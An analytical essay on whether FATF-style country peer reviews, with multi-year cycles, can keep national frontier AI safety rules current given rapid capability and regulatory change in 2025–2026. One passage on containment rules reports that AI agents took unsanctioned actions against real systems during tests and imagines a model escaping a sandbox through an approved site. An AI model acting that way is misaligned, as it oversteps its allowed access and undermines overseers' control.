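# Can multi-year country reviews keep national AI safety rules current?

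## Country peer review and the proposal to use it for AI safety

Country peer review is a common way for countries that sign an agreement to check whether the others keep to it. Experts from some member countries examine another member's laws and practice against a shared standard. Pagani, in *Peer Review*, defines it as a systematic examination of a state's performance by other states, to help that state improve its policies and meet agreed standards. Pagani wrote for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries that runs dozens of these reviews every year. Other organisations use the method for money laundering, nuclear safety and human rights.

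Since 2023, several researchers have proposed similar reviews for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. An international body would check whether each country has, and enforces, rules that limit severe risks from these models. A country's national AI safety obligations are the duties to limit these risks that it has accepted itself or placed on developers by law. The reviews may be too slow, because a full round can take six to ten years and frontier AI now changes within months.

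### How a review works

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets and monitors international rules against money laundering and terrorist financing. Its country reviews, called mutual evaluations, are the ones that AI proposals cite most readily. The shared standard is a list of 40 Recommendations, and FATF says over 200 countries and jurisdictions have committed to its standards.

According to FATF's *More about mutual evaluations*, a complete evaluation takes up to 18 months. FATF picks a team from a pool of trained national experts, and the country under review has no say in the choice. The country then sends in its laws and regulations. The team spends about four months checking them against the FATF Recommendations, longer if documents need translating, and drafts a rating for each Recommendation. It then decides what to focus on during its visit, based on the country's risks and the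 make-up of its economy. During the visit, it is up to the country to show that its system works.

The country then comments on the draft and meets the assessors face to face. Independent reviewers read the draft too, but the assessors decide what goes to the plenary, the meeting of all members held three times a year. Only a consensus of the other members can overrule them. FATF usually publishes the report about two months after approval. The country then reports on what it has fixed, and FATF can issue a public warning if the country makes too little progress on serious gaps.

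Other bodies run lighter versions. Jongen (2021), in *Peer review and compliance with international anti-corruption norms*, describes the OECD's Working Group on Bribery, in which 44 countries check one another's efforts against companies that bribe foreign officials. The first phase covers only legislation and relies on questionnaires. The second adds a visit of about a week by experts from two countries. Four officials from Germany and Iceland, supported by OECD staff, carried out the OECD's review of Italy's foreign aid between June and November 2025. They used Italy's self-assessment, written contributions from 24 partners and a long series of consultations. Reviews also vary in how far the reviewed country can bargain over the result. A committee of all OECD governments agrees the OECD's Economic Surveys by consensus. It reviews each economy about every two years, so the method does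 not require long gaps between reviews.

Reciprocity is a large part of why governments accept peer review. The OECD has argued that no country feels singled out, because today's reviewers will soon be reviewed themselves. Most peer reviews cannot impose penalties, but Jongen identifies three other ways they might change behaviour: they make each state's conduct visible to the others, create pressure from peers and the public, and let officials learn from one another.

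It is less clear whether that is enough. Jongen surveyed 192 delegates and staff of the bribery group, 74 of whom answered, and conducted 17 interviews. Participants thought the group did all three things well, but were more doubtful that these would bring a reluctant state into line. Political will at home seemed to be decisive. These are the perceptions of people with some stake in the exercise, and Jongen makes no causal claim. But Jongen chose the bribery group for its reputation as the strictest review in its field, so weaker reviews probably do no better.

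Reviewers can assess a country's technical compliance, meaning whether the required laws, powers and institutions exist, and its effectiveness, meaning whether these achieve their purpose in practice. FATF uses four ratings for technical compliance, which FinIntegrity explains by the size of the shortcomings: none for "compliant", minor for "largely compliant", moderate for "partially compliant" and major for "non-compliant". FATF used to concentrate on technical compliance, but it now puts most weight on effectiveness, which it assesses in eleven areas, because experience showed that having laws was not enough.

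The distinction applies easily to AI. A country that required developers to publish a safety plan and report serious incidents, and set up an office to receive the reports, would be technically compliant. Its system would still be ineffective if nobody in the office could tell a good plan from a bad one, or if the reports went unread. Reviewers can check technical compliance remotely from documents, but they need interviews and case files to judge effectiveness, and some of the evidence may never exist. Jongen notes that nobody has reliable figures on how much foreign bribery takes place, so reviewers count investigations and prosecutions instead. An AI review would probably face the same problem, since an accident that a regulator prevented leaves little trace.

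### How old a finding gets

In an invented example, experts review a country called Arvenia with a cut-off date of 1 March 2027, which means they consider the law and the facts as they stand on that day and leave out later changes. The report appears on 1 March 2028, so the reporting delay is one year. The cycle length, the time between one full review of a country and the next, is six years, so the next cut-off date is 1 March 2033 and the next report appears on 1 March 2034.

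The age of a finding is the time from the cut-off date to the moment someone relies on it. A foreign regulator who consults the Arvenia report on 1 March 2030 is using a finding three years old. More generally, if the cycle length is C and the reporting delay is D, the latest published finding has these ages:

- at its youngest, on the day of publication: D, or 1 year for Arvenia
- at its oldest, just before the next report: C + D, or 7 years
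- on average over its period of use: D + C/2, or 4 years

Cutting the cycle to two years lowers the average age to two years and the maximum to three, but doesn't change the minimum. Even if a body reviewed Arvenia every year, with the same delay, everything it published would be at least a year old.

Suppose Arvenia repeals its AI safety law in April 2027. The report published in March 2028 would still describe the law as in force, eleven months after its repeal. Unless the follow-up process catches the change, the error would stand until the next full assessment in 2034.

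The standard also ages during a round, which is one complete pass in which the experts review every member country against the same version of the method. Using the same version makes the ratings comparable. If the body fixes its standard in March 2027 and doesn't change it during a six-year round, the last country reviewed will have a cut-off date in early 2033 and a report in early 2034 that isn't replaced until early 2040. By then, people will be relying on a judgement made against a standard nearly thirteen years old. That may be tolerable for a subject like bribery.

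### The proposals for AI

The most developed proposal is in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023). The paper proposes that states create an International AI Organization to certify jurisdictions rather than firms or individual models. Its examples are FATF and two United Nations agencies, the International Civil Aviation Organization and the International Maritime Organization, which all examine how states regulate an industry and leave the industry itself to national authorities. To be certified, a country would have to adopt the international standards in law and show that it can enforce them, so the assessment would cover both technical compliance and something like what FATF calls effectiveness.

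Under the proposed standards, countries would license three things: the development and deployment of models trained with more than a set amount of computation, for instance 10^24 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps); the firms that train large models; and data centres above a certain size, for instance 1,000 specialised chips. National regulators would carry out the inspections. Trager and colleagues prefer this partly because international inspectors inside the leading companies could carry away technical secrets. A small state without the staff for inspections could ask the organisation to monitor its firms.

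Trade restrictions would give the scheme force. Participating states would refuse imports of goods whose supply chains involve AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could stop exporting advanced chips to those jurisdictions. Trager and colleagues also suggest making these restrictions a condition of certification, so that states would enforce them by default and would need political effort to avoid doing so. The scheme is modeled on aviation, where the United States can bar a country's airlines if that country's safety oversight falls short of the international standard.

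The proposal is much less specific about timing. It calls for the standard-setting body to revise its rules regularly and stresses that updates must reach national regulators fast. The organisation would certify states that "achieve and maintain" compliance, which implies checking more than once, but the proposal gives no interval for re-examining a certified country.

That gap matters more here than in an ordinary peer review because market access depends on the certificate. A country that weakened its rules the month after certification would keep its access until the next review, and a country that repaired its rules would stay shut out until then. Revising the standard frequently makes this worse, since each revision leaves every existing certificate based on an older text. Trager and colleagues point out that the share of countries complying with FATF's Recommendations rose from 36%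 in 2012 to 76% in 2022. That is real progress, but it took ten years and the figures cover only technical compliance.

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) is broader and less detailed. It considers four institutions, including an Advanced AI Governance Organization that would set international standards, help countries carry them out and possibly monitor compliance. In the least intrusive form of monitoring, states report on themselves, as they do under the Paris climate agreement. Alternatively, an organisation could check whether each jurisdiction has adopted good regulations and sometimes whether it enforces them, as FATF and the aviation and maritime bodies do. In the most intrusive form, inspectors visit large data centres, much as nuclear inspectors visit reactors. It is harder to get states to agree to more intrusive monitoring.

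Ho and colleagues do not give a checking interval either, though they acknowledge that international standard-setting tends to be slow and that models at the frontier a year ago are already outdated and widely available. They suggest that the organisation work with faster expert bodies, and that small groups of leading states handle urgent risks first. They also cite estimates that the computation needed to train a model of given performance falls about tenfold every two years. If that rate held through a six-year cycle, the requirement would fall a thousandfold. A model that needed 10^24 operations at one review would need only 10^21 at the next, and a licensing threshold still set at 10^24 would no longer cover it.

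A third suggestion is to expand the Hiroshima AI Process, which the Group of Seven (G7) launched in May 2023. That October, the G7 published principles and a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Shankar argues in *The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is a Model for the G7* that the process could grow as FATF did. The G7 created FATF in 1989, and FATF's 40 members now include China, which has no part in the Hiroshima process. Under Shankar's proposal, national AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would play the role that specialised financial intelligence units play against money laundering.

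Shankar is more cautious about copying the reviews. FATF assesses its members periodically and puts those that fail on a "grey" or "black" list, which can cut the flow of money into a country. An AI equivalent might restrict access to advanced models or cloud computing, but the G7 would first have to agree on a good deal of AI policy. Shankar also mentions a complaint that FATF has been slow to respond to new methods of financial crime. Shankar does not propose an interval for AI reviews either.

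Researchers have given much less attention to how often to check whether countries follow AI safety rules than to how often to update the rules. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals made since 2023. It describes one that would have states meet at least once a year to revisit the computation threshold, and cites two other researchers who think thresholds may need revision every couple of months.

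No peer review of national frontier AI rules appears to exist at the end of 2026, judging mostly by the lack of any mention of one. Scholefield and colleagues list the main international efforts as of early 2025, including the OECD's AI principles, the Hiroshima process and the Council of Europe's convention on AI, and note that many such initiatives rest on voluntary commitments or broad principles. They describe no scheme in which foreign experts visit a country and rate its AI safety rules. British and American safety institutes had jointly tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic by then, but those tests examined products. The conclusion that no peer review exists is tentative because one could have begun after early 2025.

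### The pacing problem

The worry about slow reviews is part of a wider discussion that predates frontier AI. In *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*, Marchant, Allenby and Herkert (2011) describe the pacing problem: technology changes faster than the law and ethical oversight meant to govern it. They argue that science and technology have sped up and that oversight has also slowed down. They were writing about fields including biotechnology, nanotechnology and autonomous robots.

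Long gaps between reviews are a milder problem at standards bodies. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) gives five years as the typical interval for revising a standard at the two main international bodies that write technical standards for AI. This interval is customary rather than legally binding, and the responsible committee may reopen a standard at any time.

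Country review adds another step to the process of keeping rules current. The international standard changes after the technology does, national law changes after the standard, and reviewers then report on national law as it stood at the cut-off date. Each step has its own delay, and the delays can add up.

Still, some of what reviewers examine changes more slowly than the rest. A computation threshold can be out of date within a year. It usually takes longer for a country to gain or lose a regulator with competent staff, the power to demand information and the authority to change thresholds without a new act of parliament, so a four-year-old finding about these could well be useful. Trager and colleagues seem to have a similar idea when they suggest that international standards could require national regulation capable of responding quickly. A periodic review might then help to keep obligations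 current, even though its own findings were old, by checking whether the country could update its rules. However, a government can close an office or repeal a power in a single day, and a regulator may never use its authority to revise a rule. The open question is whether a review every few years can keep national AI safety obligations current under those conditions and, if not, what would have to happen between visits.

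## What changed in frontier AI and its regulation during 2025 and 2026

FATF can take up to 18 months to evaluate one country. In the 18 months to December 2026, AI models went from failing a test designed to be hard for them to getting nearly everything right. In the same period, the United States, the European Union and China all changed or proposed to change their rules on such models.

### A reasoning test that lasted five months

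The test is ARC-AGI-3, announced on 25 March 2026 by ARC Prize, a foundation that builds AI benchmarks. It consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to experiment, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, humans can solve all of the games. The foundation tested them on about 500 members of the public, and its human baseline is the median number of moves among those who finished a level. A model therefore has to learn a game efficiently as well as win it.

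When the interactive reasoning benchmark launched, every frontier model scored below 1% on it. The best, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, according to Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*.

ARC Prize now runs the test in two ways. The standard setup gives every model the same bare interface, and the model must choose which notes to carry forward as it plays. The adapted setup uses the memory features that the model's developer built, so the model keeps its hidden reasoning from one move to the next. The dated scores below come directly from ARC Prize, except for the 70.3%, an ARC Prize figure that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

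| Date in 2026 | Model | Score on ARC-AGI-3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% standard, 99.9% adapted |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% standard, 100% adapted |

The July scores are probably from the standard setup, since ARC Prize only announced in September that it would report both standard and adapted scores. The standard setup is fairer for comparing companies, but the adapted score is probably a better guide for a regulator because users can usually access a model's memory features.

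ARC Prize does not treat a perfect score as proof of human-level general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals, which much of the real world lacks. But by the autumn, the test was of little use for ranking the best models. An OpenAI model scored 99.9% about five months after the launch, and by mid-November Google and Anthropic also had models above 97%.

### How fast the length of tasks is growing

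METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR first estimates how long each task takes a human expert, mostly by paying skilled people to do it. The tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR then runs a model on each task several times and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the time a human expert needs. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks rather than the model's working time, because a model usually finishes the tasks it can do several times faster than a person would.

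The horizon has been growing exponentially, so METR reports how long it takes to double. In its January 2026 update, METR (2026) put the doubling time at about seven months over the whole period from 2019 to 2025, 131 days since 2023, and 89 days since 2024. At 131 days the horizon grows about sevenfold in a year, and at 89 days about seventeenfold. The Arvenia report comes out a year after its cut-off date, so if either rate held, models could by then handle tasks at least seven times as long as they could at the cut-off.

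Individual models show a similar jump. METR puts Claude 3.7 Sonnet, added to its chart in April 2025, at 60 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6, added in February 2026, at about 12 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the second estimate a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, which is wide because METR has few tasks long enough to challenge such a model. The January version of the test had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed humans on only five of them. Since May 2026, METR has warned that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In the title of its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

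METR calculates the doubling time as if its human completion times were exact, which they aren't. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, included that uncertainty in the calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, though the horizons of individual models changed a good deal more. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A constant doubling time therefore does not mean that progress was steady in every sense.

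Naam (2026) raises a more damaging objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which compares extrapolations of METR's chart with data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found in real work and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolation predicted. METR itself warns that its tasks are tidier than most paid work and that models do worse on messy ones.

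Naam's comparison is a good reason not to treat the doubling time as the speed at which AI takes over ordinary jobs. It matters less for safety rules, because some dangerous tasks, such as finding and exploiting a software flaw, resemble METR's tasks more than they resemble a working week at Google. Even so, the seven- and seventeenfold figures are best read as the pace of progress on well-specified technical work.

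### Forecasts that were mostly too low

A slow review would do less harm if its designers could predict AI progress a few years ahead and write a standard that allowed for it. But most of the groups whose forecasts Todd (2026) compared with 18 months of actual progress, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, had expected too little. Superforecasters, who have the best record at predicting geopolitical events, were among those who underestimated AI most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

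Todd, a writer on AI who was more bullish than most, also underestimated its progress. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Most forecasters expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach three hours at the end of 2026, but it did so in April. The largest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

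Most people expected AI to have little effect on economic output and employment by now, and Todd thinks they were right. Events moved at only 70 to 90% of the speed in *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress. Todd's selection of forecasts leans towards benchmarks, which are easy to score, so it is better evidence of technical ability than of AI's effects on society.

Specialists who follow the measurements closely also underestimated AI progress, and their forecasts sometimes looked outdated within weeks. On 14 January 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the 50% time horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year, but by 5 March considered that much too low. ARC Prize had expected humans to keep needing fewer moves than AI, but GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

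A body that fixes its review method for six years has to make a longer forecast than any of these, guessing which capabilities will matter and which tests will still be informative near the end of the round. If recent errors are a guide, its standards are more likely to be too weak than too strict for the models released late in the round.

### How fast capabilities reach other countries

Country reviews examine what each government does within its own borders, so the speed at which AI capabilities cross those borders also matters. One way capabilities spread is through open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters. Anyone with enough hardware can then download and run these models.

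In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured each open-weight model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first matched its score on a combined benchmark index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag at release shows no clear trend. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind.

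Other measures give a somewhat longer lag. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates it at about 4.4 months, using METR's data. In cybersecurity, where the possible harm is more direct, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses figures from the research group Epoch AI. It finds that the leading open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. All of these estimates measure the lag from a closed model's public release. Companies may have had equally strong models in private before then, which would make the true lag longer.

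Even the longest of these lags is shorter than a one-year reporting delay. Suppose Arvenia has no frontier developer and, on the report's cut-off date, the best closed models can help a lot with a serious cyberattack but no downloadable model can. If the lags stay as they are, anyone in Arvenia will be able to download a model that capable about five months before the report appears. A law that licenses Arvenia's own developers would not prevent this, and a finding that the country faces little risk because it has no AI industry would be out of date before publication.

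### Changes in the rules, by date

The rules have moved quickly too, and some of the changes did not come through legislation.

- January 2026: California's SB 53 took effect. It requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The Paypers sets out its terms, and those of the New York and Illinois laws below, in *New York RAISE Act* (2026).
- June 2026: A US executive order called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement.
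- 12 June to 1 July 2026: The US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare describes this and the executive order in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).
- 2 August 2026: The European Commission gained the power to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026).
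- 16 October 2026: China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne reports in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) that the draft exempts technology that is already public and would simplify licensing for open-source exports.
- 1 January 2027: New York's RAISE Act takes effect, with duties similar to California's. A similar law in Illinois, SB 315, also starts at the beginning of 2027.

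A review of the United States with a cut-off date of 1 March 2026, published a year later, would have covered California's law but not the executive order or the action against Anthropic. The New York and Illinois laws would have been in force for two months by the time the review came out.

The action against Anthropic was important but lasted only 19 days, while a FATF team spends about four months just checking a country's laws. Reviewers who looked only at the law in force before and after the action would have seen no change. If they had relied on the text of the executive order, they would have recorded a voluntary scheme, but Lawfare's analysis calls the result a licensing system in practice. Reviewers would need interviews and recent cases to notice the difference.

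China's draft could also affect how fast capabilities spread, since the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. If the final export rules made it slower or harder to publish a new model's weights abroad, the three-month lag might grow. That would change the risks that reviewers should look for in every other country.

### Which obligations age quickly

A finding about a country's rule becomes false if the country changes the rule. It can also go out of date while the rule stays the same, if AI changes so that the rule no longer achieves its purpose. The finding is then still true, but it will mislead anyone who relies on it to judge the country's safety. This is especially likely for obligations that mention a technical quantity or method.

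Compute thresholds are the clearest example of how a rule can become outdated. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) explains that California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. If the computation needed to reach a given capability still falls tenfold every two years, as in the estimates that Ho and colleagues cited, a developer could match a model that was just at the threshold in January 2026 with only 10^25 operations by January 2028, and the new model would fall outside the definition. A reviewer could accurately report in both years that California had a threshold and enforced it, without noting that equally capable models were no longer covered.

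Required tests become outdated at least as fast. If a country had passed a law in March 2026 requiring extra safeguards for any model that scored above 50% on ARC-AGI-3, the law would have applied to no model that spring. By November it would have applied to the leading models of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, so it would not have helped a regulator decide which of them needed the closest attention.

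Containment rules are meant to keep a model under test away from outside systems, and whether they work depends on how good the model is at getting around them. A rule might require developers to block a test machine's internet access except to one approved download site. That could be enough for one model but fail with its successor, if the successor can find a way out through the approved site. Schwab and colleagues note that in July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute and two developers disclosed that AI agents had taken unsanctioned actions against real systems during tests.

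The institutions behind the rules change more slowly. Schwab and colleagues mapped the rules of 20 jurisdictions without a frontier developer, including the European Union, and found that four in five of the bodies involved have mandates that predate general-purpose AI. An assessment of those mandates from several years ago would probably still be mostly accurate, though that does not mean the mandates suit the task.

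Legal powers also tend to change slowly. Almost every body in the sample that evaluates AI lacks the power to act on what it finds. A government usually needs new legislation to change that, so a 2026 review that recorded this limit would probably still be useful in 2028. Knowing a regulator's powers can also help readers understand events after the review. Reviewers of the United States in early 2026 could not have included the withdrawal of Anthropic's models, but they could have recorded that the Commerce Department had export-control powers and asked whether those powers covered AI models.

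Staffing probably changes faster than a mandate or a legal power, but more slowly than a test score. If Arvenia's regulator has a dozen people who can evaluate a frontier model, it will probably have about as many a year later unless the government cuts its budget or AI companies hire them away. But a finding that a dozen is enough could go out of date sooner. METR, which specialises in this work, says it lacks the capacity to measure every notable release, so a team that could keep up when the reviewers visited might have fallen behind by the time they published.

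## The Financial Action Task Force round, from ten years to six

How far a review can fall behind events depends on the review body's procedure, and FATF publishes its own in detail. The version updated in October 2024 gives an almost week-by-week timetable for each evaluation (FATF, 2024). FATF amended the text again in June 2026. According to FATF's summary of the 2022 procedures as amended, a round still takes six years and countries have three years to fix the problems an evaluation finds.

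The detailed timings below come from the October 2024 text. They still seem to describe FATF's practice, because its evaluation of the United States, finished in late 2026, followed the main ones. The rules on cut-off dates, the number of reports per meeting and the maximum gap between reports were already in the draft FATF released in April 2022 (FATF, 2022).

### One evaluation, step by step

The country and the Secretariat, FATF's permanent staff, agree on a broad timeline at least 18 months before the plenary that will discuss the report. At least seven months before the visit, FATF confirms a team of usually five or six assessors, and the country sends in its documents.

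The team examines only the Recommendations for which the country's rules or FATF's standard have changed since the last report. For the others, the Secretariat carries over the earlier analysis, although the assessors can reopen a Recommendation if they have reason to doubt the old rating. This must save a good deal of work, but it also means that some findings in a new report may be older than its date suggests.

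The assessors draft their legal analysis twice before they travel, and the country comments both times. The visit takes 13 to 16 working days. Nine or ten of these go to meetings with officials, banks and other businesses, and two or three to drafting. The rest of the process is mostly checking and argument:

| Time | Step |
| --- | --- |
| 29 weeks before the plenary | The visit has ended and the team starts its first draft |
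| 24 weeks before | The country receives the draft and has four weeks to comment |
| 20 weeks before | The team spends four weeks revising |
| 16 weeks before | The country and three independent reviewers have three weeks to comment on the second draft |
| 9 weeks before | The country and the team meet face to face for about a day and a half |
| 6 weeks before | All members receive the report and have two weeks to comment |
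| Plenary | Members debate the report for three to four hours |
| Up to 6 weeks after | FATF publishes the report |

The 29 weeks are a minimum in all but exceptional cases. A country and its assessors can extend the timetable by a month or two, but only by starting earlier, because FATF does not think the stages after the visit can be shortened.

FATF normally publishes a report within six weeks of adopting it. Members first have two weeks to object to the report's quality, and FATF takes the matter further only if at least two of them raise the same serious concern. FATF published the United States report about a month after adopting it. But after adopting reports on Canada and Türkiye in June 2026, FATF (2026) expected to publish them in September or October.

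Regional bodies use the same method for countries outside FATF, and they can be slower. MONEYVAL, the Council of Europe's body for this work, carried out the first evaluation under the new method. It visited Latvia in November 2024 and published its report in February 2026, according to eucrim's *MONEYVAL sixth round mutual evaluation report on Latvia* (2026). That 15-month gap is almost twice as long as FATF's timetable allows.

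### Two cut-off dates

FATF fixes the standard earlier than it fixes the facts. Assessors use the version of the Recommendations, and of the assessment method, that was in force when the country's legal documents were due. FATF ties this date to the plenary:

- for a February plenary, 1 November two calendar years before
- for a June plenary, 1 March of the previous year
- for an October plenary, 1 July of the previous year

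Each date falls about 15 months before the meeting. Setting it early is fair to the country, which needs to know which text it must respond to before preparing its documents.

The cut-off date for the facts is the end of the visit. A law counts if it is in force by then. Assessors can mention a pending bill, but they cannot raise a rating because of it. They judge effectiveness on results, such as statistics and closed cases, that are complete by the cut-off. If the review runs on schedule, the facts in a new report are about eight months old at publication, and the version of the standard is nearly 17 months old.

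FATF therefore does not freeze its standard for a whole round. It assesses each country against the text in force on that country's cut-off date, which makes countries somewhat harder to compare but keeps later reports from relying on a very old text. It still takes years to assess every country against a revision. In June 2026, FATF amended Recommendation 6 so that sanctions against terrorists do not block humanitarian aid. The full evaluations that go to the October 2027 plenary will be the first to use the new wording, because their cut-off date is 1 July 2026. The last will come at the end of the round, in June 2031. FATF will test countries evaluated before October 2027 on the new wording through follow-up reports about three years after their evaluations.

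FATF will thus take about five years to check all its members against a single amendment. That may be acceptable for a humanitarian exemption, but two researchers cited by Scholefield and colleagues think that computation thresholds for AI may need revision every couple of months. At that rate, a body that took five years to check every country against the first version of a threshold would issue about 30 versions in the meantime.

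### Why a round takes years

FATF's schedule depends mainly on how many reports each plenary can discuss, normally two or three. With three plenaries a year, that makes six to nine reports. Of FATF's 40 members, 38 are countries and territories (FATF, 2026), so a round at this rate takes between 4.2 and 6.3 years.

Evaluating all 40 members every year would require each plenary to discuss about 13 reports. At three to four hours each, that is 40 to 53 hours of debate. The June 2026 plenary lasted three days, so delegates working eight hours a day would have had 24 hours, even if they discussed nothing else.

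Assessors are also scarce. Six to nine evaluations a year, with five or six assessors on each, require 30 to 54 assessors. Forty a year would require 200 to 240, not counting the independent reviewers. Governments have to lend these experts from their ministries, police forces and supervisors. FATF sets each member a minimum contribution and will charge those that have not met it by June 2031, so it seems to expect some to fall short. A yearly schedule would also be hard on the countries under review. An evaluation takes about 18 months, so each country would have to start preparing for the next one before finishing the last.

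Plenary time is probably the easiest of these limits to relax. FATF already approves most of its follow-up reports in writing. Members usually debate a report only if at least two delegations object to the analysis or the country has left important actions undone, and the debate should take no more than an hour on average. A review body could handle full evaluations the same way. But this would weaken peer pressure, much of which comes from having to answer to other governments in a meeting, and it would not add assessors.

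A body with fewer countries to review could review each one more often. With FATF's present plenary time, it could report on each of nine countries every year, but those reports would still be about eight months old when they came out.

### From ten years to six

FATF's earlier rounds lasted ten years on average, as it acknowledged in 2022 when it announced the change to six. It expected the shorter cycle, together with closer scrutiny and firmer follow-up, to keep governments' attention on the subject. The fifth and current round began in 2024. With 38 countries and territories to review, FATF needs about 2.1 reports per plenary to finish in six years, up from 1.3 for a ten-year round.

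The round is on schedule so far. FATF adopted the first two reports in October 2025, at the first of 18 plenaries that run to June 2031 (FATF, 2025). It followed with reports on Austria, Italy and Singapore in February 2026 (FATF, 2026) and on Canada and Türkiye in June. That made seven reports in three plenaries, when the schedule required between six and seven. The United States report in October brought the total to at least eight. But the round is less than a quarter complete, and the previous one left some very long gaps between assessments. FATF approved a report on Argentina at the end of that round, about 14 years after the country's last assessment, which The Paypers' *FATF concludes plenary marks milestones on evaluations and monitoring* dates to 2010.

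A six-year round does not guarantee a six-year cycle for each country, because FATF can change the order. A country that came first in one round and last in the next would wait almost 12 years. Under FATF's procedures, the gap should ideally be between five and 11 years. To set the order, FATF looks first at the time since each country's last report, and then at the country's level of risk and the size of its economy and financial sector. It does not consider how fast the country's laws are changing.

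With a reporting delay of eight months, shortening the cycle from ten years to six cuts the average age of a finding from five years and eight months to three years and eight months. After an 11-year gap, the oldest findings would be 11 years and eight months old.

### What happens between evaluations

Each country receives a list of key actions with its report and has three years to complete them. It then reports back, and its ratings determine how closely FATF checks its progress. Countries with good ratings go into regular follow-up, where they assess their own progress on the list without review by outside experts. Countries with weaker ratings go into enhanced follow-up, where experts from other members analyse what has been done. A low rating on just one of the eleven effectiveness outcomes is enough to put a country in enhanced follow-up. In both cases, experts check whether the country's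 laws meet any standards that FATF has revised since the cut-off date.

If a country in enhanced follow-up has not fully or largely completed every action on its list, the plenary sends a high-level mission to meet its ministers within six months. If that fails, FATF issues a public statement, and it can eventually consider suspending the country's membership.

The weakest countries go onto a faster track, run by FATF's International Co-operation Review Group. A country qualifies if, for example, its laws are partially compliant or non-compliant on 15 or more of the 40 Recommendations, or if it has low ratings on six or more of the effectiveness outcomes. It normally has one year to act. If serious problems remain, FATF agrees a new set of actions with deadlines and adds the country to a public list, usually called the grey list. The country then typically reports at every second plenary,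 or at every plenary if it falls behind. Before FATF removes it from the list, a team visits for about two days to confirm that the reforms are in place. At the June 2026 plenary, FATF took Algeria and Namibia off the list and added Bosnia and Herzegovina and Iraq.

FATF can check a country two or three times a year by limiting each check to a short list of actions. But it usually chooses countries for these frequent checks because they are weak. A country with strong ratings can change its rules just as quickly, yet it would normally report after three years.

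FATF's procedures contain two remedies for this: a clause on "diminished compliance" and a nomination for the faster track. Under the clause, if members or the Secretariat learn at any time that a country has gone seriously backwards, they can bring the matter to the plenary. FATF's examples are court rulings that weaken the authorities' powers and the repeal of important parts of the law. The Secretariat asks the country for its side of the story and prepares a paper, and the plenary decides what to do. Its options depend on what has got worse:

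- Six core Recommendations cover matters such as making money laundering a crime and requiring banks to identify their customers. If a country falls to partially compliant or worse on one of these, the plenary can order a report that may lead to a new rating.
- On any other Recommendation, the plenary can ask the country to deal with the problem as part of its follow-up.
- If effectiveness has declined, the plenary can ask the country for an overview and then decide whether an expert should look further.

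The plenary does not have to do any of this. Its members would have to agree to single out one of their own, which is probably hardest when that country is powerful.

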